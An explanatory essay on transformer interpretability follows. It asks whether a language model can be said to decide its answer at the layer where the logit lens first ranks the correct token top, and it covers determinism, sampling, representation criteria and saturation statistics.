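# Does a Language Model Decide Its Answer at the Layer Where the Correct Token First Ranks Top?

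## How a transformer's intermediate layers are read as next-token guesses

A large language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. Most current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers, often several dozen, and convert the last layer's output into those probabilities. Researchers can apply the same conversion to an earlier layer's output, and for simple factual questions the right answer often ranks first well before the last layer. Some researchers say the model decides its answer at the layer where this happens. Whether that description is sound depends on what the ranking is and how it comes about. The prompt "The capital of France is" can illustrate both.

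### From text to a ranking

The model first splits the text into tokens, the units of its fixed vocabulary. Common English words usually take one token each, so the prompt has five. Rarer words take more. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The space before a word is usually part of its token, so "Paris" with a leading space and "Paris" without one are separate vocabulary entries with separate scores.

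A lookup table called the embedding then supplies a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each vector has 1,600 entries. The model holds one vector per token position, and each of its 48 layers updates all of them.

Each update is an addition. A layer has two parts: attention, which lets a position draw on the vectors at other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of such models, write the update at layer ℓ as follows, leaving out some normalisation steps:

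h′_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

The running vector h is the residual stream. The survey credits this picture, of components that add their output to a shared channel, to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Since no layer overwrites the vector wholesale, the state after layer ℓ is the embedding plus everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added to it, and the state after the last layer L is

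h_L = h_ℓ + (everything that layers ℓ+1 to L add).

After the last layer, the final normalisation brings the vector to a standard size. The unembedding, a matrix W_U with one row per vocabulary token, then turns the normalised vector into one score per token, called a logit. The logit of "Paris" is the dot product of the "Paris" row with the normalised vector, so "Paris" ranks first when its row gives a larger product than any of the other 50,256 rows.

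A function named softmax converts logits z into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

If "Paris" has a logit of 5, "a" has 3, "the" has 2, and the other tokens are negligible, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Softmax keeps the order, so tokens rank the same by logit as by probability. However, the rank doesn't show the margin. A token can rank first with a probability of 0.84, or with only 0.02 if every other token has less.

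Under greedy decoding, the model outputs the top-ranked token, which here is always "Paris". Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so even the last layer's ranking does not determine which token appears. In this example, sampling gives something other than "Paris" about one time in six. In either case, the model appends the new token to the text and runs again to produce the next one.

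### A grid of layers and positions

We can picture the computation as a grid, with the five tokens along the bottom and the layers stacked above them. Each cell is the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position, and the largest GPT-2 has 240 cells for this prompt. The unembedding applies at every position, so the top cell above "capital" yields a prediction of what follows "The capital", and the top cell above "is" yields the prediction that matters for the answer. Newcomers often miss this. At a workshop Lincroft and colleagues ran for thirteen philosophy graduate students, participants were confused to find a prediction at every input position and not only at the end.

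A cell in the grid can affect only cells above it, in its own column or in columns to its right. This is because a layer can use only what the layers below it have produced, and attention at a position can draw only on that position and earlier ones. For example, the cell for "France" after layer 10 can change the cell for "is" after layer 11, but no cell in the "is" column can change the "France" column.

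The last column has no column to its right, so its cells affect only the cells above them, but it still receives information from the columns to its left. After layer 20, the vector at "is" contains the information attention has brought over so far, and attention in each of the remaining 28 layers can add more from the column above "France".

### The logit lens

Normally only the top cell of a column meets the unembedding. But all cells in a model have the same number of entries, as *The Latin Substrate* (2026) points out, so the matrix fits any of them. The logit lens applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding, unchanged, to an intermediate cell:

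logits_ℓ = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

The formula gives the ranking that would result if the last stage were applied right after the current layer and the remaining layers added nothing. At the last layer, no layers remain, so the formula returns the model's real output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, checks this equality for every prompt it uses.

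Some authors, including Barez and colleagues, omit the normalisation from the formula. How much this matters depends on the model. RMSNorm, a common variant, divides the whole vector by one positive number and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The division changes the probabilities but not the order of the tokens. The learned weights can change the order, unless they have already been folded into W_U.

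Lincroft and colleagues introduce the lens to beginners by asking what the model would choose if it "had to commit to a prediction right now". In ordinary operation, the model does not have to commit at layer 20. It applies no unembedding there, and the layers above receive the full vector, not the ranking that a researcher derives from it.

The logit lens also ranks some token first for every vector, even one that encodes no next-token guess. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, prove that the unembedding divides the space of possible vectors into regions, one for each vocabulary token, and that the token with the highest logit is the one whose region contains the vector. Apart from exact ties, every vector lies in one region. This is one reason for caution in the early layers, where *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes the lens's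 top-ranked tokens as hard to trust.

Before the last position, a reading may not be a guess about the next token in the ordinary sense. In one *PatchLens* example, which uses a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the layer-20 reading at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Neither word would naturally follow "Tower", but both give the tower's location, which a later position could use.

Researchers can also apply the unembedding to a single component's contribution, and the result can look quite different from the reading of the whole stream. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) does this for most of the neurons in the last MLP of the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, using 160 factual prompts. The correct token reached the top ten in only 18 cases, and for a prompt ending in "France is" the token "Paris" ranked 6,092nd. Balogh concludes that this MLP mostly amplifies or suppresses what attention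 has already put into the stream. Because the stream at any layer is a sum of contributions, reading it does not identify which layer or component supplied the answer.

### What the 2020 post claimed

The name "logit lens" comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong by the blogger nostalgebraist. The post applies the lens to GPT-2 as it processes part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, and shows the top token in each cell of a grid. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) credits the post with the first use of the technique. However, a commenter pointed to a paper on BERT, an earlier kind of transformer, that had presented essentially the same idea a few months before.

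nostalgebraist's main observation was that the distributions read from successive layers gradually converge on the final one, and often come close to it long before the last layer. Somewhere in the middle, GPT has formed a "pretty good guess" about the next token, which later layers refine. The guesses usually started as nonsense in some very early layers, then became words of the right part of speech or register, and then improved. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early reading completed the word as "autoreceptor", which later changed to "autoregressive".

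The post also tracked the rank of the final top token, which was usually high by the middle layers even where the token was not yet first. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) later described the finding as a "roughly monotonic" convergence.

There was no obvious reason for the lens to work. As nostalgebraist noted, a model could compute exactly the same outputs as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors arbitrarily between layers. It would hold the same information, but the lens would return garbage. The post offers two reasons why real models do not do this. Each layer adds to its input, so keeping the same coordinate system is easier than changing it. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is a demonstration. *VISIT* (2023) also points out that GPT models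 use the same matrix, transposed, for the embedding and the unembedding, so vectors correspond to tokens in the same way at both ends of the model.

The evidence was a handful of passages displayed as plots, not a count over a large sample, and one passage was an exception. It said that sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter, and then continued "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the lens ranked that token low until the very last layers. The model must have carried the information through the earlier layers in a form the lens did not show. The post's caveat that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it" covers such cases.

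### The emergence layer

Any method that turns an intermediate cell into a ranking of vocabulary tokens is a readout, and the logit lens is the simplest. The emergence layer is the first layer at which a given readout ranks the correct token first. For the correct token y, read at the last position of the prompt,

emergence layer = min { ℓ : rank_ℓ(y) = 1 }.

Barez and colleagues describe how this might look in a 12-layer model that processes the sequence A B C A B. The token C enters the top twenty at layer 6 and climbs, but ranks first only at layer 12, which is therefore the emergence layer.

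The "correct" token here is the one that is correct in fact, which may differ from the model's final output. In nostalgebraist's plots, GPT-2 is given "model with 175", and its early guess is "million" and its final top token is a comma, but the true continuation is "billion". A correct token that never ranks first at any layer has no emergence layer.

Published figures also depend on which tokens are ranked. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions and ranks only the four answer options against one another. Ranking first is easier this way, because an option can beat the other three even when an unrelated word ranks first in the whole vocabulary. If the answer takes several tokens, researchers commonly track only the first, as in *Semantic Gravity Wells*. Layer numbering also differs. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026), like the 2020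 post, counts layers from zero, so the last of 48 layers is number 47.

The choice of readout can matter more than any of these. *MicroLens* (2026) reports that in prompts about American cities, the state's name ranks in the top five at the city's position from about layer 22 under the logit lens, but from about layer 7 under the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the cell by an average measure of how small changes at that layer alter the final layer. Other readouts insert a trained map. The emergence layer therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the readout.

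Papers in this literature often describe models as deciding or committing. *Semantic Gravity Wells* says a 28-layer model has not yet "decided" on a token through layer 21, citing near-zero lens probabilities. Barez and colleagues write that the logit lens shows when and where a model "commits to specific outputs", though the same passage of their survey calls the method correlational. *The Hard Decision Layer* refers in its subtitle to evidence for "committed inference". If "Paris" first ranks top at layer 30 of 48, has the model decided at that layer to answer "Paris"?

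## The argument from top rank to decision, and the senses of "decided"

Papers seldom state all the assumptions needed to get from "Paris ranks first at layer 30" to "the model decides at layer 30 to answer Paris". For a token A, a layer ℓ and the last position of the prompt, the full inference has five premises.

1. Ranking: the readout ranks A first at layer ℓ.
2. Fidelity: what the readout shows is what the model itself holds as its answer at that layer.
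3. Persistence: A stays first at every later layer.
4. Use: the later layers work from what the readout shows, and do not settle the matter on other grounds.
5. Closure: nothing at other token positions can still change the output.

The conclusion is that the output is decided at ℓ.

*The Hard Decision Layer* identifies the layer where the average rank of the model's final preferred option improves most steeply, and describes it as the point where the model "commits to its final answer". An average of ranks gives evidence about ranking and persistence, but it cannot establish use or closure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) assumes fidelity when it calls a logit-lens reading the model's "current belief", although it also distinguishes the place where an answer becomes visible from the components that write it into the residual stream.

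Each of the other premises can be false even when the ranking premise is true. The unembedding gives every vector a top token, so a cell can rank "Paris" first without containing an answer. The persistence premise is false if a later layer overwrites the token. Lincroft and colleagues explain this possibility when they introduce the lens to beginners.

Use fails if the output doesn't depend on the early top-ranked token. Suppose the cell at "is" ranks "Paris" first after layer 30 but also still encodes "France" and "capital", and an MLP at layer 40 computes "Paris" again from those two. Erasing the early "Paris" would then leave the output unchanged. Closure fails if attention at layer 35 still draws on the "France" column, because replacing that column's vectors with Italy's could change the answer to "Rome".

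### What each sense of "decided" requires

People who say that a model has decided may mean any of several things, and most of them need only part of the argument.

| Sense of "decided" | Claim | Premises needed |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A given readout ranks A first at ℓ | Ranking |
| Emitted on stopping | If the computation stopped at ℓ, the model would output A | Ranking, by the readout that would produce the output |
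| Stable | A ranks first at ℓ and at all later layers | Ranking and persistence |
| Causally fixed | After ℓ, the output stays A under every change in a stated set | Use and closure, as far as that set tests them |
| Chosen | An agent selected A as its own answer | Fidelity, and further premises about agency |

For the logit lens, "readable" and "emitted on stopping" are equivalent under greedy decoding, because the lens, as Barez and colleagues describe it, reveals what the model would predict if the computation stopped at a given layer. However, this describes a shortened model. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about their own internal states, therefore calls the lens a counterfactual operation. Early exit actually stops the computation at an intermediate layer and emits the token found there.

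Stability is a stronger property than ranking top at one layer, because a token that stays on top through the last layer is the model's final top token. But checking for stability requires the later layers. The ranking at layer 30 doesn't show whether "Paris" will stay on top or lose its place at layer 44. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* defines "Decision Depth" as the earliest layer from which the final top prediction stays on top, so "decision" in that name requires only ranking and persistence.

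Stability is neither sufficient nor necessary for causal fixity. In nostalgebraist's "plasma" example, the output could have been resistant to many changes well before the lens ranked the right token high. The claim that the output becomes causally fixed at the layer where A first ranks top therefore requires ranking as well as use and closure.

### The determinism problem

If its weights don't change, the network is a fixed function and returns the same probabilities for "The capital of France is" on every run. The weights and the prompt's five tokens therefore determine the 0.84 probability of "Paris" before layer 1 has computed anything, just as 17 times 23 is 391 before anyone multiplies them.

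The same holds at every depth. Write s_ℓ for the vectors in all columns after layer ℓ, and G_ℓ for the rest of the network, including the unembedding. Then

output = G_ℓ(s_ℓ) for every ℓ from 0 to L,

where s_0 is the row of embeddings. The row at layer 30 determines the output, but so does the row at layer 3. If "decided" means that only one result can follow, every layer qualifies and the word does not pick out any of them.

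We can define "decided" relative to a set C of possible changes to the computation after layer ℓ. The output is decided at ℓ relative to C if the top token stays the same under every change in C. If C is empty, the output is decided before layer 1, and if C includes replacing the last vector with any other vector, the output is not decided even at the last layer. A claim that the model decides at layer 30 is therefore informative only if C lies between these extremes.

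A toy calculation shows how the verdict depends on the set. Let m_ℓ be the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" in logits at layer ℓ, and let δ_k be what layer k adds to that lead. If we ignore normalisation,

m_L = m_ℓ + δ_(ℓ+1) + … + δ_L.

Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 2 after layer 30 and the remaining layers add 1, for a final lead of 3. If we consider only changes that reduce the later layers' contribution by less than 3, "Paris" is safe against "Rome" from layer 30 on. It isn't safe if we also consider changes that reduce that contribution by 4. The unmodified run gives the same readings at layer 30 and at the end in both cases.

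Researchers use several such sets in practice, usually without calling them that. One is removing the upper layers. Another is activation patching, which replaces a cell with the corresponding cell from a different prompt, such as replacing the vector at "France" with one from a prompt about Italy. The handoff is the layer after which patching at an earlier token stops affecting the answer. It can differ from the layer where "Paris" first ranks top, because the two measurements concern different changes.

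Real hardware also complicates the idea of a fixed function. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared greedy decoding when a server processes a prompt alone and in a batch with others. Batching changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects the last digits of a sum in rounded arithmetic. With the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B in 16-bit precision, moving from a batch of 1 to a batch of 32 changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps, while repeating the run without changing the batch size changed none.

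All 62 changes occurred at steps where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of steps. So for this one kind of change, the size of the lead determines whether the output is fixed, regardless of whether the leading token is correct. Knowing that a token ranks top does not tell us the size of its lead. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that the probabilities also vary with hardware and batch size, though less when they are near 0 or 1.

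The determinism problem therefore remains, provided the arithmetic is also held fixed. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changed tokens in 32-bit precision over the same number of steps.

### The sampling problem

So far we have assumed that the model outputs its top-ranked token. Now suppose it samples at temperature 1. The decoder divides the logits by the temperature before the softmax, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Say token A has a final probability of 0.4, B has 0.3, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.3. Even if A has ranked first at every layer since layer 20, the model will output a different token in about 60% of runs.

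The sampled token depends on a random draw made after the last layer. A simple way to sample is to lay the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, so that A covers 0 to 0.4 and B covers 0.4 to 0.7, and then draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1. The output is B if u is 0.55 and A if u is 0.2. The layers produce the same probabilities in both cases, so no layer determines which token is output.

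Computers usually draw u from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output follows from its internal state. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that fixing this state along with the weights, context, decoder and numerical environment makes a sampled token a deterministic function of its inputs. The determinism problem then returns, because if u is fixed at 0.55 in advance, the token is already determined to be B before layer 1 runs.

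With u fixed at 0.55, suppose the last few layers raised A's probability from 0.4 to 0.6. A's stretch would then cover u, and the output would change from B to A, although A ranked first all along. Under sampling, late changes in probability can therefore alter the output even when the ranking stays the same.

Could the model at least have decided on a distribution? The natural proposal is that it has done so at the first layer after which the distribution stops changing. Each layer normally changes the vector at least slightly, so this needs a tolerance, and a measure of distance between distributions. A common measure is total variation,

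TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_v |p(v) − q(v)|.

The distance between the two distributions can be large even when the top token stays the same, and small even when it changes. If the lens gives A a probability of 0.9 at layer 30 and 0.4 at the end, and A remains the top token throughout, the distance is at least 0.5. If A has 0.41 and B has 0.40 at layer 30, and the two swap values by the end while all else stays the same, the top token changes but the distance is only 0.01.

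So we can say that a distribution has settled to within a tolerance, but it is less clear whether to call that a decision. Deciding ordinarily rules out alternatives, and a distribution with A at 0.4 leaves most of the probability on them. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and keeps it. According to the paper, a chatbot makes each answer fit the earlier ones without selecting an object at the start. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well.

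The argument relies on the model having no record of its pick. Shanahan and colleagues note that a hidden monologue naming an object would solve this problem, because the words would then be part of the text the model continues. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a teaching exercise, also treats the secret object as undetermined at the start. The game concerns a whole reply rather than a single token, and that difference also matters in the France example. If the decoder draws "a", the text may continue as "a city called Paris", and the answer is still Paris even though the decoder did not draw "Paris" first.

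### The correct answer and the given answer

The emergence layer is defined by the correct token, which a researcher takes from an answer key. The model has no access to the key, so if it decides anything, it decides what to output, whether or not that output is correct.

In its formulas, *The Hard Decision Layer* uses the option the model finally prefers to locate the "hard decision" layer, and the correct option to measure accuracy. For most of its pairings of models and datasets, accuracy rises or barely changes between that layer and the final layer. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy fell from 0.41 after the "hard decision" layer to 0.32 at the final layer.

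With 100 questions per dataset, this means that on at least nine of them the correct option led the other three at the earlier point, but a different option led later. A sample this small is weak evidence of a general decline in accuracy on hard questions, but it is enough to show that a correct token can lead at an intermediate layer without being the model's answer. On such a question, using the correct token's rank to locate the decision would assign a layer to a decision the model never made.

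Selecting only questions that the model answers correctly removes the conflict, because the correct token is then also the final token. But it also excludes cases where the correct token ranked top at an earlier layer and the model still gave a different answer, which makes top rank look like a better predictor of the outcome than it is.

### When a reading counts as a representation

Ranking evidence supports the fidelity premise least directly. This premise concerns what the model itself represents, and philosophers have proposed tests for such claims. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) gives three criteria for saying that an internal state represents a property of the input. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property.

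Harding turns the information criterion into a test with probes. A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train to predict a property Z from the vector h. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows h. A probe's expected loss is never lower than H(Z | h), so a probe with a low loss on new inputs guarantees that h is informative.

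This is a property of many vectors. Harding argues that a single vector carries information only relative to a way of decoding it. Reading "Paris" on one prompt therefore does not meet the criterion, but a lens that names the right capital for a hundred countries would. How well the lens ranks options also matters. At the "hard decision" layer of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, accuracy on everyday questions from CommonsenseQA was 0.87, against 0.25 for guessing. If the lens fails, the information may still be present, since another probe may find it.

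To test the use criterion, researchers must intervene on the vector so that every plausible decoder becomes less certain about Z, while leaving what the vector encodes about other properties unchanged. They then check whether the output gets worse. Harding shows why the other properties must stay unchanged with the sentence "The man with the children … at us", where the model has to fill in "waves" and not "wave". If an edit removes the information that "man" is singular but also disrupts the model's parse of the sentence, a worse output does not show that the model used the singular. Likewise, an edit that removes "Paris" at layer 30 might also remove "France", or the information that a place name comes next.

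Which decoders are plausible depends on the part of the model downstream. After the last layer, only the normalisation and the unembedding remain, so the logit lens is exactly the downstream system. After layer 30 of 48, eighteen more layers and the unembedding remain, so the lens is one guess among many about how those layers decode the vector. Harding leaves open how to fully characterise plausible decoders, so fidelity has no settled test at intermediate layers.

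*Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several fields, adds that information has no role in behaviour if the relevant part of the system cannot access it. For example, the top cell above "France" in the grid might rank "Paris" first, but no later cell can draw on it, so it cannot contribute to the prediction at "is".

Misrepresentation is easier to see with a wrong answer. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the lens ranks "Sydney" first at layer 30. The cell might misrepresent the capital, or it might correctly represent something else, such as the Australian city that appears most often in text. The ranking alone doesn't show which. Harding's test is to push the vector towards "Canberra" without changing anything else and see whether the output improves.

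*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions close to information and use but drops the misrepresentation condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. It also objects to making representation relative to a task. Under Harding's definition, a cell could represent the answer in a multiple-choice test but not when the model writes freely. Neither disagreement supports the inference from top rank to decision, because both accounts require use.

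### When a representation counts as a belief

A "current belief" has to be more than a representation. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the output. They propose four requirements, which a representation can meet to different degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

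Accuracy means that the decoded tags are mostly right about facts the model should have learned. This corresponds to Harding's information criterion, which a top rank at an intermediate layer can meet over a suitable dataset. Coherence means that the tags are consistent across paraphrases and logically related sentences. The reading after "The capital of France is" should agree with the reading after "France's capital city is", and inserting "not" should change it appropriately, so testing coherence, like testing accuracy, takes more than one prompt.

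Earlier work by the same researchers shows why accuracy is not enough. They tested another team's probes, which had been trained to detect true statements, on sentences containing "not". On a dataset of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had detected something that coincided with truth in the original data. Similarly, a lens that ranks the correct capital first could be detecting an association between the city and country names, which would remain even when a "not" should change the answer.

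Uniformity means that one decoding method works across subjects. The logit lens partly meets this requirement because it applies the same matrix to every prompt. But if the answer appears at layer 20 for one prompt and layer 40 for another, a researcher also needs a rule for choosing the layer. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept representations at different layers if a method could find them systematically. Choosing the layer where the correct token first ranks top doesn't meet that condition, because the researcher has to know the answer in advance.

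The use requirement resembles Harding's but is harder to test, because beliefs can affect outputs in many ways. In one of their examples, pushing "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false should make the model recommend a newspaper in the rain. If changing "Paris" at layer 30 made the model output "Rome", that would show only that the cell helps to select a word, not that the model treats a statement about France as true in other contexts.

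Persistence has no direct counterpart among the four. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss whether beliefs should stay stable during training or over a conversation, but do not settle the question. They do not consider stability from one layer to the next, so it is unclear whether a token that ranks top for three layers and then loses that rank was a belief the model lost or was never a belief.

### Choice, and "decides" as a convenient description

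The agent sense of "decided" is the strictest. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that moral responsibility requires an agent whose actions express commitments. Such an agent must have states that are meaningful to itself, not only to an observer, and must be able to treat its actions as its own. Keshet holds that transformers have neither capacity, and that random sampling does not supply them because it makes outputs unpredictable without making the model their author. If Keshet is right, a transformer does not decide its answer in this sense at any layer.

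The determinism problem does not establish this conclusion. Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if prior causes determine it, provided it comes about in the right way, for instance through a mechanism that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this and argues that transformers still do not meet that condition.

Keshet's reply to functionalism is weaker. He argues that matching inputs to outputs is not enough to make states meaningful, but functionalists define mental states by their causal roles inside a system, so they could agree and point to the internal organisation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more cautiously that there is no strong evidence of genuine intentionality or agency in these systems. Even a reader who rejects Keshet's position would need some evidence of responsiveness to reasons, which a ranking of tokens does not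 provide.

Many researchers would answer that they never meant "decides" so seriously, and that the word is a convenient description, like saying that a thermostat wants the room warmer. This deflationary view has a precedent in Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which involves predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says the stance is often helpful in practice for language models, but warns that their apparent beliefs change easily with context. Under the intentional stance, an explicit internal representation is perhaps sufficient for belief, but not necessary. Shanahan and colleagues also defend using everyday psychological words, because the technical substitutes are clumsy, but warn against taking them literally.

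The deflationary view removes the worry about agency but gives less support to the phrase "at layer 30". The intentional stance describes a system as a whole and justifies those descriptions by how well they predict behaviour, and the model's behaviour in an ordinary run does not single out a layer. Anyone who names a layer therefore has to say which predictions follow. One reader will expect that removing the upper layers won't change the output, and another that altering the "France" column after layer 30 will have no effect. "Paris" ranking first at layer 30 supports the first expectation, at least under greedy decoding, but does not test the second.

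## First reaching the top rank versus keeping it

The persistence premise requires the token that ranks first at layer ℓ to stay first at every later layer. The emergence layer cannot establish this, because it is only the first layer where the correct token ranks first. Studies that track tokens through all layers find that many tokens that rank first early on later lose that rank. How many depends heavily on which tokens the researcher tracks.

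### First crossing, last crossing and saturation

Let rank_ℓ(t) be the rank that a readout gives token t at layer ℓ, in a model with L layers. The first crossing is the earliest layer at which t ranks first. The last crossing is the earliest layer from which t ranks first without interruption until the end:

first crossing(t) = min { ℓ : rank_ℓ(t) = 1 }

last crossing(t) = min { ℓ : rank_k(t) = 1 for every k from ℓ to L }

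The emergence layer is the correct token's first crossing. The saturation layer is the last crossing of whichever token ranks first at the final layer, whether or not that token is correct. Replacing "= 1" with "≤ 10" gives the corresponding crossings for the top ten.

Suppose a 12-layer model processes two prompts whose correct answer is "Paris", and the readout gives "Paris" these ranks:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
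|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 310 | 42 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt B | 310 | 42 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In prompt A, the first crossing for "Paris" is at layer 4 and the last is at layer 9, which is also the saturation layer. In prompt B, the first crossing is also at layer 4, but "Paris" has no last crossing. Another token takes the lead at layer 12, so saturation occurs there.

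The two rows are identical up to layer 11, so no one could tell from those ranks alone that "Paris" had saturated in prompt A but not in prompt B. Researchers can identify the saturation layer only after the last layer has run.

The term "saturation event" comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), which defines it as an MLP update that moves the token the model finally outputs into first place, where it stays until the last layer. In the paper's illustration, "dog" rises from third to first and stays there. The paper also defines an elimination event, in which an update moves the current top token out of first place, as when "cow" falls from first to fifth.

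In 2,000 examples of Wikipedia text, a 24-layer GPT-2 had 1,996 elimination events and WikiLM, a 16-layer model, had 1,909. The definition selects one update per example, the one that causes the top-ranked token's largest fall, so some token led and then lost the lead in nearly every example. Other tokens mostly overtook the eliminated token, since the strongest components of the update had almost no average effect on its score. In GPT-2, the strongest components clearly raised the score of a token about to saturate.

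Saturation often came late. In a sample of 10,000 examples, GPT-2 reached it at the last of its 24 layers in 34.15% of cases and within the first 12 layers in about 12%. WikiLM tended to reach saturation earlier, with about 35% of cases in the first half of its layers and 15.22% at the last layer. Geva and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 spreads its computation over more layers.

To stop at the saturation layer, a system therefore has to predict it. Geva and colleagues compared the strongest MLP components at each layer of WikiLM with those in earlier examples whose saturation layer they already knew. Their rule stopped when the pattern looked more like past cases of saturation than like cases that saturated later. It returned the model's final token 94.1% of the time and skipped 20% of the layers on average. So the state at an intermediate layer contains useful but imperfect evidence about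 whether the top-ranked token will stay on top.

### What chance alone would produce

Multiple-choice studies may rank the correct option only against the other three. Suppose the early layers contain no information about the answer, and the readout orders the four options at random, independently at each layer. The correct option fails to lead at any one layer with probability 0.75. Over ten layers,

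P(leads at least once) = 1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 0.944.

With ten layers of noise, the correct option would rank first at least once in about 94% of questions, and in 58% it would do so within three layers. It is much less likely to stay first. The probability that it ranks first at all of the last three layers is 0.25³, or about 1.6%. Among the questions where it ranks first at some layer, it ranks first at the tenth layer in only about 26%.

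Real layers are not independent. Each adds an update to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers tend to give similar rankings, and ten layers offer fewer than ten separate chances. A simple model shows the effect. Let each layer keep the previous leader with probability c, and otherwise pick a new leader at random from the four options. Then

P(leads at least once) = 1 − 0.75 × [1 − 0.25(1 − c)]^9.

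With c = 0, the figure is the original 94%. It falls to 77% with c = 0.5, 53% with c = 0.8, and 25% with c = 1, where the top-ranked token never changes.

A readout can rank the correct option first at some layer just because it favours certain options regardless of the question. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* finds that the option that leads on average changes repeatedly across the layers of Pythia-6.9B, with some preference for A in the middle layers. If a readout always put A first in the early layers, the correct option would lead there only when the answer was A. If it always put A first at one layer, B at the next, and then C and D, the correct option would lead at some layer for every question.

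When the correct token is ranked against the whole vocabulary, chance would explain almost no early leads. If GPT-2's 50,257 tokens were in a uniformly random order at each layer, the correct token would rank first at least once in ten layers with a probability of about 10/50,257, or 0.02%.

Even before training, networks rank some tokens first more often than others. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave 10,000 random token sequences to networks with random weights. In a GPT-2 with 1.2 billion parameters, a single token ranked first at the output for up to 10.2% of the sequences, compared with 0.002% under a uniform ranking. Which token it was depended on the random starting weights. The bias was far weaker in a small network built like Llama 2, where no token ranked first for even 0.1% of the sequences.

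In trained models, the bias is towards common words. "The" accounts for around 4–5% of the tokens in English Wikipedia, so a readout that put "the" first at layer 1 for every passage would rank the correct next token first in 4–5% of cases without using the passage. It would never rank "Paris" first. An early top rank is therefore weaker evidence that the model has used the passage when the token is common than when it is rare.

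### Correct tokens that lead and then lose

In an appendix to *Darkness Visible*, Balogh applies the tuned lens, a readout with a trained map for each layer, to the 12-layer GPT-2 Small on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. The reported counts are enough to estimate how often the correct token, meaning the one that comes next in the text, loses the top rank after reaching it.

The correct token never ranks first at any layer in 53.0% of cases. It ranks first at one or more layers in the remaining 47%, but at the last layer in only 39.0%. So in about 8% of all cases, the correct token ranks first at an earlier layer but not at the last. That is about 17% of the cases in which it ever ranks first. Balogh does not report the 17% figure, but it follows from the table.

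The table also lets us calculate the minimum share of cases in which the correct token loses the top rank at each layer. At the last layer, the correct token ranks top for the first time in 3.0% of cases, but the total share of cases where it ranks top rises by only 1.7 percentage points, from 37.3% to 39.0%. It must therefore lose the top rank there in at least 1.3% of cases. The minimum is the same at the layer before and no higher than 0.9% at any earlier layer, so net losses are largest near the end of the network.

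Balogh's table labels these first arrivals "first lock-in", although about one in six of the tokens does not rank top at the end. The layer of first arrival varies widely between examples. After "Abraham", "Lincoln" ranks top at the first layer. In another prompt, "moon" overtakes "planet" in the second-to-last layer's MLP. In a prompt about the speed of light, "second" reaches the top rank only at the last layer.

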